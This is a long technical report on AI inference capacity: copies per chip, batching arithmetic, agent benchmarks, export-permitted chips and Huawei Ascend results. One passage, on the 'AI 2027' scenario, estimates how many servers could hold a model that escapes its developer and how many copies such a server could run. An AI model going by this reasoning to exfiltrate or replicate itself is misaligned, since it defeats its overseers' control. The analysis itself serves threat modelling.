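Much smaller models have run much faster. NVIDIA reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured a median of 3,431 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B, Google's 31-billion-parameter model, on NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX system with 100,000 tokens of text. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* cautions that this was a private, pre-release system, while the competing figures came from services open to customers. According to NVIDIA's specifications, an LPX rack has 256 chips with 500 MB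 of SRAM each, or 128 GB in total. K3's weights would fill 13 of these racks, although operators can also pair LPX racks with GPU racks that do part of the work.

| Model | Parameters | Hardware | Tokens per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 8 B200s, one copy | 494 | SemiAnalysis benchmark |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | unpublished | Cerebras, size unpublished | up to 750 | company figure |
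| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 59 Cerebras wafers | 1,000 to 2,000 | company's general claim |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | Cerebras CS-4 | over 4,400 | company figure |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | Artificial Analysis, before release |

Cerebras also says that the CS-4 can exceed 1,000 tokens per second on models with more than 10 trillion parameters, but it extrapolated this figure from internal tests. The claim is plausible if such models are wider than K3 but not much deeper, because the number of layers and wafers a token passes through would then grow slowly.

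The amount of hardware needed for high speed is falling. Cerebras now uses GPUs for prefill and its wafers for decode, and Talpade reports that this produced five times as many tokens per megawatt on one Cerebras service without slowing any copy down. On December 1, 2026, NVIDIA and Cerebras announced systems that combine GB300 racks for prefill with Cerebras wafers for decode.

### Compared with human speed

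Adults read English silently at about 240 words per minute and speak at about 150, or roughly 5 and 3 tokens per second. At 68 tokens per second, Fable 5 generates text about 20 times as fast as a person speaks. GLM-5 on TileRT is about 150 times as fast as speech, and GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras is about 225 times as fast.

The gap is much larger for reading, which should be compared with prefill. A person needs 25 minutes to read a 6,000-word contract, while a model can process it in well under a second.

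Thinking is harder to compare because it has no agreed unit. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people take in and act on information at about 10 bits per second, whether they are typing, playing video games or solving puzzles. English text carries very roughly one bit per letter, and a token is about four letters long, so 10 bits per second corresponds to two or three tokens per second, which is close to the speed of speech. The comparison is loose because the estimate is based on behavior, and a great deal of mental work may never show up there.

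These ratios probably overstate how much faster a copy gets work done, because people do much of their thinking without words. An experienced doctor, for example, may recognize an illness at a glance, while a model often has to write out hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning to reach the same answer.

Work also involves waiting for programs to run, experiments to finish or other people to reply. If a task takes equal time writing and waiting, a copy that writes ten times as fast finishes it only 1.8 times as fast. Tests that involve little waiting show larger gains. Er reports that GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras answered the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, in about 11 hours, while Fable 5 took 78 hours. Sol finished about seven times as fast while writing eleven times as fast, though the two models may also have written different amounts. On a set of professional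 tasks, Sol finished 5.6 times as fast on Cerebras as on OpenAI's standard service.

But a copy can run for all 168 hours of a week, about four times as long as a full-time employee works.

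## How many copies can share the same chips?

When a server runs a single copy, its arithmetic units spend most of each step waiting for weights to arrive from memory. Batching uses that time by sending the latest token of every running copy through the model together. The chips read each block of weights from HBM once per step and apply it to the whole batch. Copies don't have to start or finish together, because the software can add and remove them between steps.

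In Finn's example of a 70-billion-parameter model on two H100s, a single copy would write 97 tokens per second. With 50 copies sharing the chips, each would write about 82, which is only 15% slower, and total output would be more than 40 times as high.

This can't continue forever, for three reasons. First, the chips must read a separate cache for each copy, although copies that begin with the same text can share that part. Second, each copy adds arithmetic, and in Finn's calculation, the arithmetic for the weights starts to take longer than reading them at about 295 copies. Third, the caches eventually fill the memory.

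In a mixture-of-experts model, each of the first hundred or so copies requires the chips to read additional experts, because its token needs some that no other token in the batch is using. After that, additional copies mostly use experts that the chips are already reading. But each of K3's experts handles only about one in 56 tokens, so keeping the arithmetic units busy requires a far larger batch than in a dense model.

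### One rack with thousands of copies

Epoch AI calculated these limits for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 GB200 chips, as a step toward estimating worldwide capacity. Each copy reads 8,000 tokens and writes 1,000. The rack can perform 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second and read 576 terabytes per second.

In prefill, the 32 billion active parameters require 64 billion operations per token, or 512 trillion for the whole input. These take 0.7 milliseconds per copy, and attention brings the time to about 1 millisecond. Reading the weights takes 0.9 milliseconds however many copies there are, so arithmetic limits prefill speed for any batch larger than one.

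Decode takes 1,000 steps. Reading 500 GB of weights at every step takes 868 milliseconds in total, and reading one copy's cache of about 0.3 GB at every step adds 0.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one copy takes about 0.3 milliseconds in total. Each additional copy adds more reading time than arithmetic time, so decode alone is never limited by arithmetic.

Operators can overlap the two stages. While the chips wait for memory during decode, they can process the input of the next group of copies in pieces, a technique called chunked prefill. The time for a full cycle, in which every copy in the batch receives its 1,000 tokens, is then:

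cycle time = the longer of arithmetic (1.3 ms × copies) and reading (869 ms + 0.5 ms × copies)

Reading takes longer than arithmetic until the batch reaches a crossover size, which Epoch AI puts at about 870 copies. The formula above gives about 1,090. The results differ because Epoch AI first gives the arithmetic time in decode as 0.3 milliseconds per copy, but uses 0.5 when it combines the stages. Recalculating the time from K2.6's 64 attention heads and 61 layers gives just under 0.3, so the higher crossover is probably correct for this idealized rack. With either figure, 870 copies would each run at about two thirds of the speed of a copy running alone.

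Real chips fall short of these rates. Epoch AI's calculation predicted speeds about five times too high on average before Epoch fitted it to benchmark runs. The fitted calculation uses the 30% of stated bandwidth and the 5-millisecond delay mentioned earlier, and assumes that chips reach 65% of their stated arithmetic speed. The table applies all three corrections to the formula.

| Copies on the rack | Ideal speed per copy | Ideal total | Corrected speed per copy | Corrected total |
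|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 tokens/s | 1,150 tokens/s | 127 tokens/s | 127 tokens/s |
| 100 | 1,090 | 109,000 | 124 | 12,400 |
| 870 | 767 | 667,000 | 107 | 93,000 |
| 5,000 | 154 | 769,000 | 62 | 308,000 |
| 10,000 | 77 | 769,000 | 40 | 400,000 |

(The table assumes that every step reads all the weights. A single copy needs only the active ones and could reach about 195 tokens per second on the corrected rack.)

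On the ideal rack, adding copies beyond about 1,000 slows each one down without raising total output. On the corrected rack, total output is still rising at 5,000 copies, because more copies can share the time taken up by the fixed delay and the slow reading. The crossover moves to about 8,700 copies, or 4,500 with Epoch AI's higher figure for decode. With 10,000 copies, each runs at about a third of the speed of one copy alone, and the rack produces over 3,000 times as much text as it would with one. The copies' caches take up 3,000 GB, which fits easily in the rack's 13,400 GB.

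Epoch AI requires at least 35 tokens per second per user, roughly what several commercial services offered in spring 2026. At that speed, the formula allows about 11,800 copies producing 410,000 tokens per second in total, close to Epoch AI's corrected figure of 400,000. This agreement supports the arithmetic but is little evidence that a real rack would reach this output. The largest benchmark runs in Epoch AI's data used far fewer than 72 chips, so the figures for thousands of copies are extrapolated from smaller systems.

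Speculative decoding and batching use the same spare arithmetic capacity. Epoch AI estimates that speculative decoding triples decode speed at a given batch size while bandwidth is the limit, and raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2 once prefill is included. It also makes arithmetic the limit at a smaller number of copies, so it helps an operator who wants the most text from a full rack less than one who wants a few fast copies.

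Longer texts reduce the number of copies much more. With 25,000 tokens of input, Epoch AI's crossover falls from 870 copies to 130, and with 128,000 tokens its estimate of total output is about a fortieth of the estimate for 8,000. Most of that drop comes from prefill, since Epoch AI assumes that the chips reprocess the entire input for every 1,000 tokens of output. But an agent working on a long task repeatedly sends nearly the same text, and the software can keep the cache between requests. Estimating how many agents fit on a rack therefore requires tests with real sessions.

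### Counting agents at a fixed speed

The testing firm Artificial Analysis published such a test in June 2026. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes how the test replays recorded sessions in which AI agents fixed problems in public code repositories. Sessions run to as many as 200 turns, and requests contain between 5,000 and 131,000 tokens, with a mean of about 27,000. Where an agent would run a program, the software instead pauses for as long as the real tool would take, typically about a second, according to *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*.

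The June version measured the largest number of agents a system could serve while meeting minimum standards of service. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the easiest standard required three quarters of requests to run at 20 tokens per second or more, and 95% to produce their first token within 10 seconds. The stricter standards required 60 tokens per second with a first token within 5 seconds, and 180 tokens per second with a first token within 3 seconds. The software doubled the number of agents until the system missed a target, then narrowed down the highest number that still passed.

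NVIDIA published results for its newest rack at the time and for its older H200 chip. The last row and the totals per installation can be calculated from the other figures.

| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GB300 rack | H200 server |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 8 |
| Agents per chip | 57.5 | 1.4 |
| Agents per installation | about 4,100 | about 11 |
| Agents per megawatt of chip power | 61,400 | 2,600 |
| Chip power per agent | 16 watts | 385 watts |

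It isn't clear which speed these figures refer to. NVIDIA's table lists a target of 30 tokens per second and stricter standards of 100 and 300, but Artificial Analysis lists 20, 60 and 180, and an NVIDIA announcement of the same results also mentions 20 and 60. The table may come from an earlier version of the benchmark. *NVIDIA AgentPerf and the Battle to Define the Agent Infrastructure Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026) gives 91,507 agents per megawatt for the GB300 rack at 20 tokens per second. Multiplying agents by speed gives about 1.8 million tokens per second per megawatt, almost exactly the same total as NVIDIA's table gives at 30. This supports the earlier-version explanation, because the totals would match if the rack was already close to its maximum output and could serve more agents only by running each one more slowly. Callahan's article is a secondary source and the match could be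 a coincidence, but 30 tokens per second is the best reading of NVIDIA's table. At 20, the rack would serve about 6,200 agents.

The comparison between the chips is less reliable than the count for the GB300. NVIDIA's engineers tuned the software for the GB300, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 itself and warns that the H200's performance may have more room to improve. DeepSeek V4 Pro was new, and Artificial Analysis saw set-ups for it improve almost daily. Better software could narrow the gap considerably, although the H200 also has less memory and can't do 4-bit arithmetic.

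Artificial Analysis calculates agents per megawatt using only the power that the accelerators and their HBM draw. A data center also has to power ordinary processors, network equipment and cooling, so each megawatt supplied to the building would support fewer agents than the table shows.

Even with those reservations, arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how many agents a chip can serve. A GB300 performs about 7.5 times as many operations per second as an H200 when each runs at its lowest supported precision, but it served 41 times as many agents. Fast links between the chips also help a rack serve more agents, because they let it spread the experts over all 72 chips and give each expert a larger share of the batch.

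At any moment, some of the 4,100 agents are waiting for a tool rather than writing, so the figure is hard to compare directly with the 10,000 copies on Epoch AI's rack. V4 Pro also has about 50% more active parameters than K2.6, and the sessions are longer. Given those differences, a two- to threefold gap between a calculation and a test on different chips is fairly small.

Artificial Analysis has since stopped publishing a maximum number of agents. It now tests each system at a fixed set of loads and plots total output against the speed of each request, so there are no newer counts to compare directly with June's. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports NVIDIA's own measurements of its next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which delivered up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt on coding agents. Such ratios tend to peak at speeds that the older system can barely reach,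 so multiplying the 4,100 agents by 30 would be a mistake. In November 2026, NVIDIA also reported leading results for the new rack on agents in MLPerf Endpoints, another benchmark.

### Long sessions and the memory they hold

AgentX, the benchmark that SemiAnalysis built from recorded Claude Code sessions, puts much more strain on memory. Quilici and colleagues logged their company's requests to AI agents and collected more than 8,000 sessions with 610 billion tokens, which had cost the company over $3 million. They published 393 of the sessions. Each has at least 20 requests and no more than 10 subagents at a time, according to SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*. A subagent is an additional running copy that the main one starts for a narrow task, and it works from its own new text. About 44% of the sessions use subagents, so the number of running copies is somewhat higher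 than the number of sessions.

To protect the staff's privacy, the published data contain only the length of each request and which parts of it repeat earlier ones, not the original text. The test software fills each request with made-up code of the same length. A drafter guesses differently on artificial text, which would distort speculative decoding, so the benchmark fixes the number of accepted guesses at values measured on real coding tasks. Each run starts with sessions already partly complete and lasts an hour. SemiAnalysis runs AgentX with different numbers of sessions and publishes the resulting speeds and waiting times, but the benchmark sets no minimum speed.

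In the data, the median input is about 142,000 tokens and the median output is 444. Almost all of the input is the session's own history, which the agent resends with every request. Without a cache, the chips would have to process about 320 input tokens for each output token, and prefill would take up most of their time, as in Epoch AI's estimate for long texts. In practice, more than 95% of the input can come from the cache, which leaves about 7,000 tokens to process in a typical request.

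Reusing the cache saves arithmetic but requires memory. Between requests, the agent runs a program or reads a file, and the median pause is 3.84 seconds. About one pause in ten lasts longer than a minute, probably because a person has to reply. During a pause, the session needs no arithmetic, but its cache still takes up space. If the operator moves the cache to the server's ordinary memory (DRAM), the chips have to load it back before the next request, but this is quicker than recomputing it. In one test on AMD chips, loading the cache for 32,000 tokens from DRAM took about 0.32 seconds, while recomputing it took 2.5 seconds.

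SemiAnalysis measured how much of V4 Pro's input was already cached. With 384 sessions on eight B300s, 91% of the input was cached in HBM and another 1.4% in DRAM. With 196 sessions on eight B200s, 73% was in HBM and almost 20% in DRAM. Both servers therefore avoided recomputing about the same share of the input, but the B200 server fetched much more of it from DRAM, which is slower.

SemiAnalysis attributes this to the B200 server's smaller cache, which is about half the size of the B300 server's. But the B200 server also had about half as many sessions, so the room per session was about the same on both. A likely explanation is that a smaller cache handles uneven demand less well. Each chip keeps the caches of its own sessions. A B200 had room for about 2.8 million tokens and served 25 sessions, so a few very long sessions could push the others out of the cache. A B300 had twice the room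 and twice the sessions, so a few long sessions would take up a smaller share of its cache. If this is right, adding memory beyond the minimum brings a more than proportional benefit.

SemiAnalysis also found that a GB300 rack produced up to 2.83 times as much text as a GB200 rack when running V4 Pro on shorter requests, and attributed the gain to the GB300's 50% larger memory per chip. The H200 could serve a few sessions well, but at higher loads it relied so heavily on DRAM that the delays became unreasonable.

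A shortage of memory can also stop a system completely. Quilici and colleagues describe a test with 32 simultaneous sessions in which each request reserved space for its entire cache before loading any of it. After 28 requests, the memory was full of reservations and every request was waiting for the others to release space. When engineers changed the software to reserve space in smaller pieces, the same test completed 120 requests.

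Software caused many of the limits in these benchmarks. A fix to one AMD program raised the share of text it could reuse from under 6% to 96%. On another system, a new rule for alternating between prefill and decode increased V4 Pro's output by 141%, though the typical wait for the first token rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds. Counts from mid-2026 therefore probably understate what the same chips can do with later software.

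How much a long wait matters depends on the work. Quilici and colleagues expect most commercial services to deliver the first token within 5 seconds for 90% of requests. They note that far longer waits are acceptable for very long-running agents, because no user is waiting on them. An operator who cares only about total output can therefore put more sessions on a server than a company whose customers expect quick responses.

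The number of agents was probably limited by speed in AA-AgentPerf and by memory in AgentX, where sessions were much longer. If free memory holds as many tokens per gigabyte as on the B300 server, a GB300 rack with one set of V4 Pro's weights has room for almost 600 million tokens. AA-AgentPerf's 4,100 agents, at a mean of 27,000 tokens each, would need only about 110 million.

### Why the average is not the minimum

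The GB300 rack runs 4,100 agents on 72 chips, an average of 0.017 chips per agent. But V4 Pro's weights alone need four chips, so running even one agent takes about 230 times the average.

On the B300 server, each of the 384 AgentX sessions used about 3.7 GB of the space left for caches. The first session needs about 869 GB, almost all of it for the weights, while the next hundred together need 370 GB, or the memory of 1.3 chips. The table extends this to other numbers of B300s, assuming that the number of sessions that fit is proportional to the memory left after loading the weights. It does not show how fast the sessions would run.

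| B300 chips | Memory left after the weights | AgentX sessions that fit | Chips per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | none (1 GB short) | 0 | no session possible |
| 4 | 287 GB | about 77 | 0.052 |
| 8 | 1,439 GB | 384 (measured) | 0.021 |
| 72 | 19,871 GB | about 5,300 | 0.014 |

The model needs at least four chips to run, which is enough for dozens of sessions. Eight chips can run five times as many sessions as four, because the additional chips don't have to hold another set of weights. The average number of chips per session keeps falling as the installation grows.

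A 2025 discussion of the scenario *AI 2027* shows how easily the two figures get mixed up. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain develops Agent-2, a model that could escape and survive on its own. The forum post *Most Questionable Details in ‘AI 2027’* objected that Agent-2 sounded so expensive to run that it could copy itself to only a few servers, whose administrators would surely notice. A commenter replied that OpenBrain could run roughly a million copies with about 15% of the world's AI computing power. A server would then need roughly one ten-millionth of the world's AI chips to hold one copy, and the commenter thought that many servers probably had that many, including some academic clusters and hobby projects.

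Companies had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025, and one ten-millionth of that is two chips. (Dividing 15% by a million without rounding gives three.) That is not far below the four B300s that V4 Pro needs, or the six that can hold K3, but only because the scenario assumes about one copy for every three chips. If the commenter had assumed 57.5 copies per chip, as on the GB300 rack, the same division would have given about a fifty-eighth of a chip. The method is unsound because better batching shrinks the result without reducing the memory that the weights take up.

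The commenter's conclusion is sounder than the calculation. If Agent-2 were about the size of K3, it would fit on a single standard server with eight B300s. Many academic clusters would have enough chips, but a hobbyist with one or two would not. A model several times larger would need several linked servers, which would rule out more of the candidates.

The division also underestimates what a successful copy would gain, because the commenter treats a server that just meets the requirement as hosting only one copy of Agent-2. Any server that can hold the weights with some memory to spare can usually run dozens or hundreds of copies, though each runs more slowly than it would alone.

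The number of copies that a stock of chips can support therefore depends on how the chips are grouped. Ninety-six B300s in twelve servers could run about 4,600 sessions of V4 Pro. If the same chips were in 96 different offices with no fast links between them, none could hold the whole model in its HBM.

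## How well do older and export-permitted chips run frontier models?

Racks of Nvidia's newest chips run the most copies, but many accelerators in use are older, and US export rules keep the newest ones out of China. Older chips can still run the largest open models if enough are linked together. They serve fewer copies per chip, and the gap is much wider for agents that work on long texts than for short conversations.

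### What the United States allows China to buy

The first US limits on AI chips for China, in October 2022, applied only to chips that exceeded thresholds for both arithmetic speed and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800, which had almost the same arithmetic speed as the A100 and H100 but slower links. In October 2023, the government dropped the threshold for links, so arithmetic speed alone could make a chip restricted, and both new chips became illegal to sell to China without a license.

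The rules measure arithmetic as total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H800 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,832. The 2023 rules restricted every chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of 2,368.

In April 2025 the government halted H20 sales too. Nvidia told investors that the new license requirement covered the H20 and any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. Three months later the government allowed sales again, as Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

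The current terms for exporting chips to China date from January 2026 and follow a decision President Trump announced the month before, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), lets officials consider licenses case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, H100 and A100 meet both limits. For faster chips such as the B300, officials presume they will refuse a license.

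The rule also requires that the chip already be on sale in the United States, and China may receive at most half as much of the chip's computing power as US customers have. An independent US laboratory must test each shipment, and military users may not have access, even remotely. Nvidia made the H20 for China and has sold almost none in the United States, so the cap would allow almost no H20 exports. H20 sales therefore probably still depend on the separate 2025 decision.

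Few of these chips have reached mainland China. The US approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but China requires its own import licenses. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the US allows each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, while several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China and had no current plans to resume. As of December 2026, US law allows H200 sales to China under license, but Nvidia is not selling any there.

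Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. Since November 19, exporters have needed a license to supply data centers that provide these companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, as Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This threshold is equivalent to about 758 H200s or 200 B300s.

### Weak at training, strong at decode

Since decode depends mostly on memory bandwidth, a limit on arithmetic restricts training more than it restricts running a finished model.

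| Chip | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link speed | 8-bit operations per second | Lowest precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 600 GB/s | 624 trillion (integers only) | 16-bit; 4-bit for integers |
| H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 1,979 trillion | 8-bit |
| H800 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s | 1,979 trillion | 8-bit |
| H20 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 296 trillion | 8-bit |
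| H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 1,979 trillion | 8-bit |
| B300 | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 1,800 GB/s | 5,000 trillion | 4-bit |
| Ascend 950PR | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 2,000 GB/s | 1,000 trillion | 4-bit |
| Ascend 950DT | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 2,000 GB/s | 1,000 trillion | 4-bit |

(The B300 figures are for the version in 72-chip racks. The Ascend figures are those Huawei announced in September 2025, before the chips were on sale, so the finished products may differ.)

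The H20 has 15% of the H800's arithmetic speed, so training a model in the same time would take almost seven times as many chips. But it has 20% more memory, 19% more memory bandwidth, and links between chips that are more than twice as fast.

At ideal speeds, H20s can run DeepSeek's R1 slightly faster than the same number of H800s, even though the H20 is far worse for training. R1, a reasoning model built on V3, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and its weights take one byte each. Suppose a single copy runs on 16 chips, reads 4,096 tokens and writes 1,000. Reading takes about 303 trillion operations, which 16 H20s could do in 64 milliseconds and 16 H800s in 10. Writing means moving 37 GB of active weights a thousand times, which takes 0.58 seconds on the H20s and 0.69 on the H800s. The total is 0.64 seconds on the H20s and 0.70 on the H800s.

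R1 also fits on fewer H20s. Eight have 768 GB of memory, enough for the weights, while eight H800s have only 640 GB.

The H20 loses this advantage when many copies share it, because its arithmetic speed becomes the limit once each 8-bit weight read from memory is used for about 37 tokens. On an H100, this happens at 295 tokens.

The 2026 rule limits memory bandwidth as well as arithmetic, which makes it harder to design another chip like the H20, but the bandwidth limit is loose. A chip just under both thresholds would have about 80% of the B300's bandwidth and a third of its TPP. The rule also requires exporters to report a chip's memory capacity but doesn't cap it. AMD's MI325X has 256 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 6 terabytes per second, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, and its TPP of 20,800 is just under the rule's threshold. A server with eight MI325Xs has 2,048 GB, enough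 to hold K3's 1,561 GB file, while a server with eight B200s has too little memory. China may buy the MI325X under license, but not the B200.

### What the chips have achieved

The most detailed public account of a large service on export-permitted chips comes from DeepSeek, which published a day's figures for V3 and R1 in early 2025. DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) reproduces them. In 24 hours, the service handled 608 billion input tokens, 56% of them from cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. It used about 227 servers on average and 278 at its peak, each with eight H800s. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens per second.

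These figures imply that about 93,000 copies were writing at any moment, since 168 billion tokens a day is 1.94 million per second and each copy wrote 21 per second. They shared about 1,800 chips, or 51 copies per chip. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, running one copy around the clock cost less than a dollar a day.

DeepSeek also reported that a server doing prefill read 73,700 tokens per second, including cached ones. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* gives 14,800 tokens per second for a server doing decode. At those rates, the day's traffic would need about 96 servers for prefill and 131 for decode. The total matches the reported average of 227 servers, so the published figures are at least consistent with each other.

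*Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group runs R1 on H20 chips. Each instance uses two servers with 16 chips in total for decode, and two more servers for prefill. Ant Group offers three levels of service, which differ mainly in how many copies share a chip.

| Copies per H20 | Copies on 16 chips | Tokens per second per copy | Total tokens per second |
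|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 768 | 15 | 11,400 |
| 32 | 512 | 21 | 10,800 |
| 12 | 192 | 35 | 6,800 |

At the speed DeepSeek's users received (the middle row), an H20 server generates 5,400 tokens per second, about 36% of what DeepSeek got from an H800 server. The comparison is rough because DeepSeek's figure is an average over real traffic, while Ant Group's comes from a later benchmark. Counting an H20 as 0.15 H100-equivalents, based on its arithmetic speed, would understate the number of copies it can run by more than half. But its total output is much lower than its bandwidth suggests.

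The H20's limited arithmetic capacity explains this. With 512 copies and a drafter that gives each copy two tokens to check, the chips process 1,024 tokens per step. R1 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, so each expert handles about 32 tokens, close to the H20's limit of 37. Checking four tokens per copy would double that to 64, well past the limit. When Ant Group tried it, total output fell by 18%. With one copy per chip, the same change raised each copy's speed from 43 to 52 tokens per second, because the arithmetic units had spare capacity.

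The next table compares decode and prefill speeds for V3 and R1. The H100 figures come from LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), a test on 96 chips. The GB200 figures come from a follow-up, *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025).

| Hardware | Input tokens per second per chip | Output tokens per second per chip |
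|---|---|---|
| H20 (Ant Group) | 2,060 | 675 |
| H800 (DeepSeek) | 9,200, including cached tokens | 1,850 |
| H100 | 6,540 | 2,790 |
| GB200, 8-bit experts | 18,470 | 9,090 |
| GB200, 4-bit experts | 26,160 | 13,390 |

LMSYS tested the GB200 at two precisions, which shows how much of its speed advantage comes from using fewer bits. With experts at 8 bits, a GB200 generates text 3.3 times as fast as an H100. Using 4 bits for the experts and 8 instead of 16 for attention multiplies its speed by about 1.5, to 4.8 times that of an H100. Most of the advantage on these short requests therefore comes from faster links, better software and memory bandwidth 2.4 times as high.

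### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei's current generation comes in two versions built on the same silicon. The 950PR is a cheaper chip for prefill, and the 950DT has faster memory for decode and training. By its announced specifications, the 950DT matches the H20's memory bandwidth and has more than three times its arithmetic speed. It has half the H200's arithmetic speed at 8 bits, but at 4 bits it reaches about 2,000 trillion operations per second, roughly the H200's 8-bit speed. The H200 does not support 4-bit arithmetic.

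Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) report in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* that DeepSeek has run part of its official V4 service on Huawei chips since the day of release. They also examined a recording of the smaller V4 model running on 16 of Huawei's 950DT chips, in which Huawei's software overlapped communication with arithmetic and did the scheduling on the chip instead of on the server's main processor. Only Nvidia's software could run DeepSeek's R1 on the day it came out in early 2025, but both Nvidia's and Huawei's could run V4 on its first day.

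This shows that the chips can run a frontier open model for paying customers, but not how many copies they can serve. Shan and colleagues had measured V4 on Huawei chips and planned to compare the results with those from the H200 and B200, but the article gives no speeds. In a 2025 paper on a system with 384 older Ascend 910C chips, Huawei's engineers reported that each chip generated 1,943 tokens per second with R1, while every copy produced at least 20. That is about what DeepSeek got from an H800 and almost three times Ant Group's result for the H20. Huawei made the measurement itself on a carefully tuned system, so ordinary customers may get less.

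### Why agents widen the gap

On short requests, a GB200 generated text almost five times as fast as an H100. In the AA-AgentPerf test with V4 Pro, a GB300 served 41 times as many agents as an H200, even though the H200 is better than the H100. The two comparisons use different chips and models, but those differences are far too small to explain the increase from almost five times to 41 times.

InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's benchmark, has few current results that help answer this question. It has tested R1 at 8 bits on the H100 and H200, most recently in February and May 2026, with 8,000 tokens of input. For agent sessions with GLM-5.3, SemiAnalysis lists B300 results at 4 bits but none for the H200, and *Agentic Inference Costs*, its ranking of chips by cost, omits both the H100 and H200. Quilici and colleagues report that the B300 delivered 12 times as much performance per dollar as the H100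 with Qwen3.5, a smaller open model. With V4 Pro, however, the H200 was competitive with the B200 on performance per dollar when it served few sessions.

Memory is one reason for the gap. After loading V4 Pro's weights, a server with eight H200s has about 33 GB left per chip for caches. A server with eight B300s has 180 GB left per chip. A 72-chip rack has 276 GB left per chip because it stores the weights once, while nine eight-chip servers would each store their own copy. DeepSeek's H800s could serve 51 copies per chip partly because the average conversation was about 5,000 tokens long. Coding agents often work with twenty times as much text.

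But the H200's 11 agents should not have filled its memory. If each million tokens takes 37 GB, as on the B300 server, and the software reserves a tenth of the memory, the H200 server has room for about 4 million tokens. Eleven agents averaging 27,000 tokens each need only 0.3 million. If the software stored the whole cache on every chip, there would be room for only about 0.5 million tokens, or 19 average agents, and a few long sessions could use it up. Either the H200 reached its speed limit before its memory filled, or its software wasted most of the memory. Better software could help in both cases.

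The lack of 4-bit arithmetic matters less. An H200 can store weights at 4 bits and convert them just before use, which still saves memory and bandwidth. Hyperstack must have done this when it ran K3 on 32 H100s, because the weights would have needed 2,800 GB at 8 bits and the chips had 2,560 GB. But the conversion takes extra computation, and the arithmetic runs only at 8-bit speed. Operators who use an 8-bit version of the model also lose the memory saving, and V4 Pro would then take up roughly 1,600 GB, too much for one H200 server.

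Eight-chip servers are a disadvantage when experts are spread over many chips. Zhang and colleagues found that about half of the traffic between experts stayed on the fast links inside a server when they used 16 H20s, but only a quarter did when they used 32. With 32 copies per chip, doubling the number of chips reduced each chip's output from 675 to 585 tokens per second. A 72-chip rack keeps all of this traffic on fast links. In an early test of V4 Pro, Shan and colleagues got up to five times as much output from a GB200 rack as from B200 servers, which use the same generation of chips.

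For agents, the evidence on racks is mixed. Quilici and colleagues found that with MiniMax M3, another open model, ordinary B200 and B300 servers did better per dollar than racks. The program that assigns requests to chips had to track many long texts and became a bottleneck, and some of the rack's software was poorly tuned. Racks probably explain less of the gap on agents than on short requests.

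Software may be the largest unknown. In the six weeks after V4 Pro's release, engineers raised the B200's output per megawatt by a factor of about 1.7 through software alone. AMD's MI355X at first gave each user one or two tokens per second, then improved more than a hundredfold in a month. Older chips get less tuning. Quilici and colleagues write that the H100 and H200 run K3 poorly partly because neither NVIDIA nor vLLM's developers have focused on tuning it for those chips. With equal effort on both chips, the factor of 41 would almost certainly be smaller.

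The US threshold for remote access, at which a supplier renting chips abroad to a Chinese company needs a license, is 758 H200s or 200 B300s. The H200s have more than twice the total bandwidth of the B300s and almost twice the memory. But at AA-AgentPerf's rates, the H200s would serve about 1,100 agents with V4 Pro, while the B300s in racks would serve about 11,500, or ten times as many.

### Slower, or unable to run the model

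Older chips can still run a model if enough of them are linked to hold the weights. The next table shows how many eight-chip servers are needed to hold R1 at 8 bits and the released files of V4 Pro and K3.

| Chip | Memory per server | R1 (671 GB) | V4 Pro (865 GB) | K3 (1,561 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, H100 or H800 | 640 GB | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| H20 | 768 GB | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| H200 | 1,128 GB | 1 | 1 | 2 |
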